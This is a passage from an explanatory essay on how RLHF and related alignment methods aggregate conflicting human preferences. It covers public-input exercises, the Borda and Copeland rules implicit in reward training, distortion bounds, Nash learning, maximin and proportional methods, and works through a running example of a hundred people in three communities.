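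*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that no amount of anonymous data solves this problem. Its proofs use populations whose members have different rewards but whose pooled choices are identical. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), however, concludes that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The results differ because the second paper adds the assumption that each person's utility is a weighted sum of response features that the developer can measure. Even under that assumption, one comparison per person gives no information about how unequally people fare, so it can't help a developer protect the worst-off group. Two comparisons per person can, as can one in which people also say how strongly they prefer their choice.

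Asking the same question repeatedly reveals how strongly people feel only if those who care less waver more. In the example of the hundred people, everyone chooses consistently, so asking twice about a and d would reveal two firm camps, but not that d has the slightly higher total utility (60 against 58). A graded question would work better for that. Halpern and colleagues also mention asking people for the best of three responses and recording how long they take to decide, since hesitation can signal a weak preference.

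These methods are harder to use outside a paid study. A platform may collect millions of comparisons but few from any one user, as *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes. Community Alignment suits these methods unusually well because its median annotator made 67 comparisons and many annotators judged the same prompts.

Even if two people consistently disagree, they may not hold different values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) cites evidence that annotators often disagree because of vague prompts, the style of a response or a refusal to answer. Someone who always dislikes bullet points will answer as consistently as someone who always wants a religious reply. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises the possibility that some annotators have no real preference. Letting people answer "neither" or "I don't mind" would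 at least identify some of them.

### Asking the public for principles

People can also say directly what rules a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to help choose a chatbot's rules. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers sought a roughly representative sample of adults by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on existing rules and propose new ones. The organisers used a measure of consensus to select statements, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it.

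The public's constitution agreed with Anthropic's in some areas and differed in others. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks. This is encouraging evidence that public input need not make a model worse. But a test of social bias doesn't show whether participants got the behaviour they asked for, and Huang and colleagues were testing their own project.

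Everyone in the sample was American, although people use Anthropic's models in many countries. Participants also voted on general rules, without reference to any particular conversation. Peter and Devlin criticise this because a rule that sounds right in general may not suit every use. In the example of the hundred people, members of A and C might all vote for "respect people's beliefs" and still want a and c respectively, so agreement on a principle can hide a disagreement that the model will face.

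OpenAI avoided this problem by asking people about examples. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a survey of over 1,000. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. A model had written three of the responses to cover a range of opinions, and GPT-4o had written the fourth.

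OpenAI compared people's choices with its Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

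A high average can also hide a community that nearly always disagrees. Suppose a specification ranked the four answers in the example exactly as community A does. A would agree with it on all six pairs of answers, B on three and C on only one. Average agreement across all hundred people would still be 72.5 percent. One would need the figures for each community to find out whether OpenAI's 80 percent hides such a group.

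OpenAI turned the largest gaps between people's rankings and the Spec's into proposals for changing the text. A researcher and a reasoning model each read the feedback and drafted changes. The researcher noticed things the model missed, such as that participants would want a response to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but using the model was easier to scale up.

OpenAI then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside because of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, reports that the changes affected guidelines on political content. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that participants couldn't see from single examples, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. For instance, a person who approved of an erotic story might not have thought about children's safety.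 OpenAI said it needed more deliberation and expert advice before making more consequential changes.

These are fair reasons for caution, but the survey was weakest on disagreement between communities. OpenAI focused on preferences participants shared and left disagreements for later research, so a community whose view differed from everyone else's could take part without affecting the Spec. Participants also had to read English, which excluded many people whose views are most likely to differ from those of English-language annotators. And OpenAI didn't check with participants that its proposals matched what they had meant.

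The same participants had given OpenAI more detailed data than rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how each person rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, then released about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict one another. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. The difference matters for minorities because, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge, the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version has one criterion for including relevant Islamic context and another for avoiding moral or religious commentary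 unless the user requests it. The core version has criteria for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but none for Islamic context. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", one core criterion is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree, but some religious parents would not.

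They also turned the criteria into scores for comparing responses. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same average and a single rater. Averaging brings back the problem of the two populations. If half the participants rate a criterion 10 and half rate it −10, its weight is zero, the same as if everyone had rated it 0. This difference is lost in the score, but other researchers can still find it in the full dataset, which contains the separate ratings.

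In a follow-up study, 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, putting about three in four pairs in the right order. The core version did as well as the full one. The discarded criteria may still be important, because a test against the crowd's overall ranking gives little evidence of whether a score also works for a minority.

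OpenAI published CoVal in January 2026 as a tool for research and diagnosis, and did not promise to train its models on it. Anthropic released a constitution the same month and credited far fewer outside contributors than the roughly 1,000 people who voted in 2023.

### Who controls the data and its use

In all these exercises, the developer chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Peter and Devlin describe Collective Constitutional AI, PRISM and several similar projects as consultative, meaning that people give their views but have no power over the finished model. They report that in its later models Anthropic adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for, although the company acknowledged that the public's constitution overlapped little with its own. Consultation has so far given the public little control, whether or not consulting more people would give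 a developer any right to speak for them.

A developer might reply that someone has to take responsibility for a model's behaviour, and that a thousand volunteers can't be held to account if it helps someone commit a crime. This is a good argument for keeping a veto on matters of safety, but a less convincing one for leaving out harmless rules that the public chose and the company didn't. Companies could at least publish each rejected proposal with the reason for rejecting it, so that participants could see what happened to their suggestions.

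Communities could also own the data themselves. Peter and Devlin point to the Māori community in New Zealand, which developed and licensed data about itself, and so could decide who used the data and on what terms. They imagine something similar for characters in video games. A community would use its own texts or judgments to train a small set of adjustments to a shared model, then license the adjustments to a game company without handing over the original data. If the company wrote an insulting storyline, the community could withdraw the licence.

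Anyone can examine open datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment, which helps outsiders check a developer's claims, but contributors can't easily stop a company from using their answers in ways they dislike. A community with good reason to distrust technology companies might prefer a restrictive licence, even if researchers learn less.

Ownership also has drawbacks. Many communities lack the time, money or technical skill to train even a small part of a model. Someone must also decide who speaks for the community and signs the licence. Peter and Devlin suggest that a dissenting group could split off and train its own version. This is easy enough for game characters, but they don't recommend it for chatbots that advise voters, because a separate model for each party could leave people hearing only their own side. For those chatbots, they propose that parties, citizens and independent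 monitors work on one model together, with some central oversight.

The right to withdraw gives a community little influence over a general-purpose model that everyone shares. If the 15 members of C withhold their data, the developer can train on data from the other 85 people, 55 of whom belong to A. A's share of the feedback then rises from 55 to 65 percent, and the members of C may still have to use the model.

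## The voting rule implicit in reward training

An and Du point out that the usual way of training a reward model applies the Borda rule, even if the model's designers mean to stay neutral. This rule scores an option by how often people prefer it to the others. In the example of the hundred people, it picks the compromise d, although a beats d by 55 votes to 45. Ordinary choices about data and training can make a win instead.

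### The Bradley–Terry loss

The formula that links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, but the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss. Write r(y) for the score of response y. Each time an annotator prefers y to z, the comparison adds

log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

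to the total. It adds 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if y is two points ahead and 2.13 if y is two points behind. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive, and widening a lead that is already correct saves less and less.

### From the loss to the Borda rule

Halpern and colleagues show that training ranks the responses to a prompt by Borda score if developers have unlimited comparisons of those responses, draw the two responses in each pair independently at random, and can give every response any score.

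1. Take the comparisons between y and one rival, z. If developers raise y's score very slightly, the loss changes at a rate equal to the predicted share of people who choose y minus the actual share. A higher score for y therefore reduces the loss if the prediction was too low, and increases it if the prediction was too high.
2. At the best fit, no small change to y's score can reduce the total loss. The predicted and actual shares must therefore be equal on average over all of y's possible rivals, though they can differ for any one rival.
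3. The actual average is y's Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers y to a randomly drawn response. (If the draw produces y itself, it counts as a tie.)
4. Every response faces the same set of rivals, so the predicted average is higher for a response with a higher fitted score. Since the two averages are equal, the response with the higher Borda score must also have the higher fitted score.

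In the running example, an answer's Borda points are the total votes it wins against the other three answers. Only the differences between fitted scores matter, so the table sets answer a's score to zero.

| Answer | Votes against a | Votes against b | Votes against c | Votes against d | Borda points | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 45 | 70 | 85 | – | 200 | 0.06 |
| a | – | 55 | 85 | 55 | 195 | 0 |
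| b | 45 | – | 85 | 30 | 160 | −0.40 |
| c | 15 | 15 | – | 15 | 45 | −1.86 |

With these scores, the reward model predicts that d would win 51.5 votes against a, 61.3 against b and 87.2 against c. These predictions add up to d's true total of 200, but the first gets the winner wrong, since 55 people prefer a to d. Four scores can't reproduce all six pairwise results, and training matches the totals but doesn't match every pairwise result.

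If annotators had compared only a and d, a would be about 0.2 points ahead. Adding b and c to the comparisons reverses the order, although nobody has changed their mind about a or d. Such reversals can happen when a voting rule relaxes the last of Arrow's four demands, that the order of two options depend only on how people rank those two.

A higher score for d also doesn't guarantee that the trained model will usually give that answer. If the original model gave all four answers equally often, then with an optimisation strength β of 1, the trained model would give d 37 percent of the time and a 35 percent. Even with a β of 20, it would give a about 24 percent of the time. If the original model instead gave a twice as often as d, a would remain more common than d until β reached about 12.

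### What the Borda rule favours

The Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers. Here d wins although it is nobody's favourite, because everyone puts it second, while 45 of the hundred people put a third or last. A majority can therefore lose if its favourite is unpopular enough with everyone else, which gives some protection against capture. That protection is weak, since a would win by 201 points to 200 if two members of C joined A.

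Distinctive answers do badly. Answer c, the favourite of 15 people and the last choice of the other 85, gets only 45 points. A reply to a mourner that speaks of meeting again in heaven may comfort some believers far more than anything else, but it will probably lose to a polite expression of sympathy that nobody minds. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the Borda rule favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate.

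The rule also ignores how good the compromise is. In the example, d is worth 0.6 to everyone. If it were worth only 0.2, all the rankings would stay the same and d would still win, but total utility would be 20, compared with 58 for a. Whether a compromise is fair or just a poor answer depends on how strongly people prefer each option, which a click doesn't record.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

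If developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, as many do, training follows a different rule, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. It ranks options by the number of head-to-head votes they win. Answer a wins three, d wins two, b wins one and c wins none. The bloc's favourite now comes first because the minority's choices on each pair were removed before training.

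Majority labels also remove any natural limit on a's lead. In the tidied data, a never loses a comparison, so raising its score always reduces the training loss further. Its final lead depends on when developers stop training and on any penalty they place on large scores. With individual labels, the 45 votes for b and for d keep the scores closer together.

If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the Copeland rule can produce a tie. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that noise in the training data then decides the winner, which may leave half the population dissatisfied for no good reason. The paper likens reward training in general to the Copeland rule. This comparison is right when developers train on majority labels, but if they train on each annotator's own choices, the Borda result applies.

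### How near-copies change the winner

A language model often writes the same answer in several ways. Suppose we add a reworded copy of a to the candidates, and everyone ranks it just below the original. Answer a gains 100 votes from being compared with the copy, and d gains 45. The totals become 295 for a and 245 for d, so the bloc's answer wins, even though the hundred people rank the four original answers as before.

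Some of this lead comes from the assumption that everyone prefers the original to the copy. The next table shows what happens if people choose evenly between two versions of the same answer.

| Candidates | Points for a | Points for d |
|---|---|---|
| The four original answers | 195 | 200 |
| One copy of a, which always loses to a | 295 | 245 |
| One copy of a, with people choosing evenly between versions | 245 | 245 |
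| Two copies of a, with people choosing evenly between versions | 295 | 290 |

This happens because d does better than a only against b, which d beats with 70 votes and a beats with 55. For d to win, b must appear among the candidates more than a third as often as a and d combined, counting copies. If the original model rarely writes b, its developers will collect data in which a wins, however careful the annotators are. This can happen without anyone intending it, though an organised group could also add near-copies on purpose.

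Developers can delete exact duplicates, but it is harder to decide when two different wordings give the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others.

1. Developers represent each response as a point in a space, so that similar responses are close together.
2. They imagine drawing points from the whole space at random and assigning each one to the nearest candidate response. A response's weight is the share of points it receives.
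3. They multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses, and add a small penalty on large scores.

Near-copies split the area that a single response would have had. Suppose each of the four original answers has a quarter of the space. When a copy of a is added, a and the copy get an eighth each. If people choose evenly between the two versions, a's weighted Borda score is 61.25 percent and d's is 62.5 percent, the same as before the copy was added, so d wins again.

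The proof that this method works assumes that people's choices change gradually as the responses do, so that they choose about evenly between near-copies. If all hundred people consistently preferred a to its copy, as in the first version of the example, a's weighted score would be 67.5 percent and it would still beat d. The method therefore corrects for having many versions of an answer, but a trivial difference can still affect the result if everyone notices it and chooses the same way.

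Someone must also decide what counts as similar. Suppose b and c both quote scripture, but from different religions, and the developers' measure treats them as two versions of one answer. Each then gets a sixth of the space, while a and d get a third each. Answer a wins by 58.3 percent to 57.5 percent, because b now has too little weight to help d. An engineer who thinks of this measure as a technical detail may have settled a dispute between communities without noticing.

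### When training overrides unanimous agreement

If everyone prefers y to z, then everyone's ranking gives y more Borda points than z, and training that can set each response's score independently will score y higher. Real reward models can't set scores independently, because they have to score responses that no annotator has seen. They calculate each score from the response's features, using the same parameters for all responses, so changing the parameters to fit one comparison can worsen the fit to another.

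In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that reward training can reverse a unanimous preference. They studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add up the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains their example, which uses six responses in two groups of three. Two of the responses are nearly identical, and all annotators prefer the same one, but the best-fitting reward model gives the other a higher score. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many other loss functions.

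*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example with only one annotator. In the version below, the features are detail and courtesy, and the annotator cares twice as much about courtesy as about detail.

| Response | Detail | Courtesy | Value to the annotator | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
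| z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers z to y, but the reward model scores y higher. In this example, the squares of the two feature weights must add up to 1, so raising one weight means lowering the other. Both comparisons with x involve a large difference in detail, so a high weight on detail greatly reduces the loss. The comparison between y and z involves only small differences, so getting it right reduces the loss very little. The best fit therefore gives detail a weight of 0.998 and courtesy only 0.055.

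Developers don't usually impose such a strict limit, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. If some annotators prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, a large gap between the two scores results in a high training loss, whichever one scores higher. Training therefore keeps the weights small, and comparisons that are common or involve large differences have the most influence on them.

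Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores produced by a small neural network with one hidden layer and limited parameters. Their counterexamples need only three annotators, two of whom agree about everything. For polynomials of degree two, eight responses are enough.

These constructions are contrived, so they don't show how often the failure happens in practice. Reward models built from large language models are far more flexible than the ones in the proofs, and a hundred people will seldom agree completely on a contested question. Complete agreement is more likely if the voters are a few principles in a constitution, which is the case that interests Hollender and Kraiczy most. In that case, one response could be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another and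 still get a lower score.

Choosing different comparisons may help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the responses in each pair differ by the same amount. Even then, the model may contradict a majority whose preferences are perfectly consistent. No real dataset is this even, but a developer could get closer by adding comparisons of responses that differ in rarely tested ways.

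### How much welfare a voting rule can lose

If a reward model records only choices, it may pick a response that makes people much worse off on average than another would. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large this loss can be. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with k times the utility as the score. A higher k means that people's choices follow their utilities more precisely. If k is 10, someone whose utility is 0.1 higher for one response than for another will pick it about 73 percent of the time, and someone whose utility is 1 higher will almost always pick it.

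A method's distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method achieves the highest possible average for every population. A distortion of 5 means that for some population, the best policy would give people five times as much utility on average as the method does.

For example, suppose that 30 people get a utility of 1 from y and nothing from z, while 70 people get 0.1 from z and nothing from y. With k at 10, the 30 nearly always vote for y, and the 70 vote for z about 73 percent of the time, so z wins by roughly 51 votes to 49. The average utility is 0.07 with z but would have been 0.30 with y. Counting votes would measure total utility correctly if the chance of choosing y rose linearly with the difference in utility, but the formula flattens out as the difference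 grows, so the count gives too little weight to the 30 people's stronger preference.

Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds for large k. The second column assumes no limit on how far training can move the model from the original, and the third assumes a limit.

| Method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about k/2 | at least about k/2 |
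| RLHF, which follows the Borda rule | at least about k, and at most a multiple of k² | grows at least exponentially with k |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about k/2 | about k/2 |

Some loss is unavoidable, because populations with different utilities can produce the same votes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method that skips the reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

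The exponential growth in the third column is the more worrying result for RLHF, since developers nearly always limit how far training moves a model. This result also assumes that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. If the draws are correlated, RLHF's distortion may have no upper bound, even for a fixed k. The guarantees for independent draws therefore don't cover the negatively correlated sampling used for Community Alignment.

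Distortion describes the worst case, so a method with poor bounds can still do well on a particular population. Among the hundred people, for example, the Borda rule picks d, the answer with the highest total utility of the four.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible bound because it aims for a maximal lottery, a random choice among answers that no other random choice beats on average by majority margin. A maximal lottery can be found through a game in which two players each secretly pick an answer, everyone votes between the two, and the winner scores the margin of victory. Any strategy that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does, is a maximal lottery.

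In the earlier circle of three voters, always picking x would lose to an opponent who always picks z. The maximal lottery picks x, y and z with probability one third each, and no strategy beats that on average. It can be computed directly from the circular preferences without ranking the three responses, whereas a reward model must rank them or score them as tied.

Nash learning trains a language model to play this game. Developers first train a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer without scoring each one separately. The language model then writes responses that compete with those of an opponent, usually another version of itself, and training makes the winning responses more likely. The goal is a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps both players close to the original model.

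The example of the hundred people shows what the good bound leaves out. Answer a beats b by 10 votes, c by 70 and d by 10. A player who ever picks anything else does worse on average against an opponent who always picks a, so the maximal lottery always picks a. In general, the maximal lottery picks the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. The result also holds with some noise in people's choices. If k is 5, a still beats d by about 51 votes to 49.

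This is a good result by average welfare. Answer a has a total utility of 58, only about 3 percent below the 60 of the best answer, d. But the 15 members of C get nothing from a, and would each get 0.6 from d. Low distortion guarantees that average welfare is close to the best possible, which can be true even when a minority gets nothing.

So in this example, the method with the better guarantee serves C worse than the Borda rule does. The Borda rule doesn't reliably protect minorities either, since one well-placed copy of a changed its choice. Exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, though Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines guarantees for separate groups. Another approach builds protection into the objective, by maximising the welfare of the worst-off group or giving each group a proportional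 share.

### Who gains and who loses

Distortion summarizes a method's effect on everyone in one number. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect on each person separately. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. For each feature, they calculate how much more of it people get from the model's choices than from random choices between the options, and they call this list of numbers the model's impact. A person's gain or loss is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

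With this method they show that RLHF on pooled data has exactly the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking one of each prompt's annotators at random and following that person's choice. Like the Borda result, the proof uses the fact that training matches people's choices on average, not pair by pair. It also requires that the prompts in training resemble those in use, and that the model picks each response as often as the fitted scores predict, which corresponds to an optimisation strength of 1. With stronger optimisation, the two procedures no longer have the same effect, and the majority gains.

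Following a random person can lose a lot of welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most others lean slightly the other way. The method seems fair because everyone has a chance of deciding, but the person chosen will usually be one of those who hardly care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss has no limit in the worst case.

They then measured the loss on four sets of real choices. In the first, people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with the food charity 412 Food Rescue chose who should receive a donation. The third was the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom to save in an unavoidable accident, and the fourth was Community Alignment, with 2,387 annotators. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices. The table compares following a random person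 with the policy that has the highest total welfare. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice.

| Choices | Features | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 7 | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 41.8% | 41 points |

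The more people agree, the less is lost by following one person chosen at random. In the kidney and food choices, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed on how much each one mattered. In the other two sets, they often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad.

Some of the measured disagreement may be error. The estimated preferences predicted 88 percent of a person's other choices about kidneys, but only 60 percent in the Moral Machine, where guessing would get 50 percent right. Noisy estimates can make people look more divided than they are, which would exaggerate the loss. The assumption that utility is a weighted sum seems to matter less. When the researchers allowed for curved relationships between features and utility, using the simpler model reduced welfare by at most 4 percent.

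The researchers also looked at individuals on Community Alignment, assuming that people choose very consistently. Pooled RLHF, the random-person procedure and even the policy with the highest total welfare all left some annotators worse off than if the model had picked between the responses at random. The researchers then set a floor on each person's welfare and looked for the policy with the highest total welfare that respected it. This has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The floor prevented the worst losses but lowered average welfare, and raising it lowered the average further.

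Most of that loss came from protecting a few people with unusual preferences. Removing one of them from the data raised everyone else's welfare. A developer who sets a floor can therefore expect pressure to leave such people out, and their exclusion would be hard to notice in a dataset that doesn't record who made each choice.

Pooling the data also limits what developers can do about the problem. The researchers show that if every annotator has equal weight on every prompt, changing the mix of prompts does little to help, because at most one model can match the population's choices exactly. If developers know who made each choice, they can weight annotators differently from prompt to prompt, and ordinary training can then reproduce any weighted average of people's preferences. The calculations cover choices between pairs of recorded options, and the researchers didn't retrain a language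 model to test whether its written answers would change similarly.

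## Giving minorities a share of the outcome

A developer who wants to treat community C better must first decide what share of the outcome its 15 members should get. Several standards exist, and they can lead to different answers for the same hundred people.

Under the maximin rule, the developer picks the answer that gives its worst-off community the most utility. In the example, that is d, which gives every community 0.6. Answers a and c leave at least one community with nothing, and b leaves two with 0.1. Choosing among the answers at random can't improve on d, because no answer gives the three communities an average utility above 0.6.

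Under proportional representation, a group's influence is proportional to its size. The model would answer *a* 55 percent of the time, *b* 30 percent and *c* 15 percent.

| Outcome | Utility for A | Utility for B | Utility for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a, b and c in proportion | 0.58 | 0.355 | 0.18 |
| Always d | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Every community does worse under the proportional mixture than under d, so nobody has a reason to insist on the mixture. If d were worth only 0.5 to everyone, B and C would still prefer it, but A would prefer the mixture, which gives A 0.58. The maximin rule would still choose d, and A could complain that 55 people were giving something up for the sake of 45.

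A model can also show several answers side by side, so that each sizeable group finds one it accepts. If there is room for k answers, a group has a claim to one of them when it contains at least 100/k of the hundred people. If people accept only their favourites, A has a claim once the model shows two answers, B once it shows four, and C only once it shows seven. If everyone also accepts d, then d alone is enough. (The core and Nash welfare, two further standards, tie a fair share to what groups could obtain for themselves.)

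### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the maximin rule to language models. They first proved what they call an impossibility result about training with a single reward model. Take one group and compare two models, one trained on everybody's pooled feedback and one trained for that group alone. The group's loss from the pooled model is at least a constant multiplied by

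(how distinctive the group is) × (1 − the group's share of the feedback).

A group is distinctive if its choices differ from another group's more than anyone else's do. The second factor is 0.85 for a group with 15 percent of the feedback and 0.45 for one with 55 percent. So if the two groups are equally distinctive, the smaller one's guaranteed minimum loss is nearly twice as large.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because any single model must leave some groups dissatisfied when they want different things. Even d leaves each community 0.4 short of its favourite. The theorem is more useful as a warning about which groups pooled training is likely to serve worst.

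The method itself doesn't need to know anyone's religion or nationality, but it does need to know which choices came from the same annotator.

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts a reward model for each.
2. A program assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, then repeats the assignment until the groups settle.
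4. During training of the language model, the program repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, and adjusts the policy to raise that score.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated annotators wanted cheerful film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Training on pooled feedback produced cheerful reviews that were too long for the minority, while the maximin method produced reviews that were cheerful and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because the two preferences are compatible.

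In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. They varied the size of the majority and measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
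| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance even when the majority was only two to one. The effect carried over to the language model. After pooled training at ten to one, its answers beat the untrained model's only about 45 percent of the time when judged by the minority's taste, in each of three pairs of tastes. Maximin training raised this to between 56 and 60 percent, with no loss to the majority.

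With only 50 test prompts, a gap of two or three points could be chance, but the gap for the minority was at least ten points each time. Part of that gap came from the unequal data. Compared with pooled training on equal numbers, the maximin method's advantage for the same group was between two and eight points. The grouping step sorted every simulated annotator correctly after four rounds, but that test also used groups of equal size. A real minority that is outnumbered ten to one and whose members don't all share the same taste would be harder to find.

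Maximin ignores how many people are in each group. This protects C, but it also lets a tiny group with extreme tastes determine the answer. Suppose one more person joins the hundred and forms a group alone. This person gets nothing from a, b or c, 0.05 from d, and 0.1 from a fifth answer, e, which is worth 0.11 to everyone else. Maximin now picks e instead of d, which gives the new person 0.05 more but lowers the other hundred from 0.6 to 0.11 each. A developer could ignore groups below a certain size, but would then have to decide how small a community can be before it loses its protection.

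The rule also requires comparing different groups' scores, and preference data doesn't support this well. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, since only the differences between them matter. If one group's scores all happen to be five points lower than another's, that group will look worst off whatever answers the language model gives. Developers can set a common zero, for instance by scoring the original model's answers as zero for every group, but this choice affects which groups get help.

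A community can also lose its protection if the developer looks for too few groups. Suppose that answer d is worth 0.4 to everyone and the developer looks for only two groups among the hundred people. Sorting people by how often they agree on pairs of answers would put C with B, since C is small and disagrees with A even more. The best policy for the worse-off of these two groups gives answer a 39 percent of the time and answer b 61 percent, which gives each group an average of 0.45. But C's members get only 0.06. If the developer had looked for three groups, maximin would have picked d and C's members would have got 0.4.

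### Matching a group's numbers

Proportional methods take group size into account, so one person can't overrule a hundred. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups people by their favourite response and sets out four requirements, or axioms, for a training method.

- Monotonicity: if people move a response up their rankings, the model doesn't give it less often.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the model favours the one they prefer.
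- Population-proportional alignment: the model gives each response at least α times as often as people rank it first. If α is 1, nobody's favourite appears less often than its share of supporters.
- Bounded manipulability: a group's size limits how far it can push its favourite by misreporting its preferences.

In their ideal forms, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF and Nash learning both fail the proportionality axiom for any α above zero, because they can give the same response every time. Following a randomly chosen person satisfies all four axioms, but developers can't reproduce that procedure from anonymous comparisons, because populations with different favourites can produce the same results. For example, half of one population might rank three responses x, y, z and the other half z, y, x, while half of a second population ranks them y, x, z and the other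 half z, x, y. Every pair is tied in both populations, but y is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore calculate a ceiling on the share of people who like each response best. The ceiling is the response's share in its worst head-to-head vote, because people choose their favourite over any rival. The model gives each response with a probability proportional to its ceiling. For the hundred people, the ceilings add up to 145 percent, so each response's probability is its ceiling divided by 1.45.

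| Answer | People who like it best | Ceiling | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 55% | 55% | 38% |
| b | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| c | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| d | 0% | 45% | 31% |

Each community's favourite appears 69 percent as often as exact proportionality would require. The rest of the probability goes to d, because the pairwise votes are consistent with up to 45 people liking it best. The communities get about 0.59, 0.43 and 0.31, which is more than each would get from an exactly proportional mixture but less than each would get from d alone.

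Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. Answer a is the Condorcet winner, so a method that always picks the Condorcet winner would never give b or c. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy both principles, but they offer a setting that moves gradually from one to the other by favouring responses with higher ceilings. At a setting of 10, the model would give answer a 74 percent of the time, d 22 percent, b 3 percent and c less than half a percent.

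They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the films recommended by RLHF and Nash learning to a random pick about 78 and 77 percent of the time, but at least one film that some people liked best had no chance of being recommended. The most proportional version of the new method gave every film at least 49 percent of its fair share. People preferred its recommendations to a random pick 60 percent of the time, so its improvement over random recommendations was nearly two-thirds smaller.

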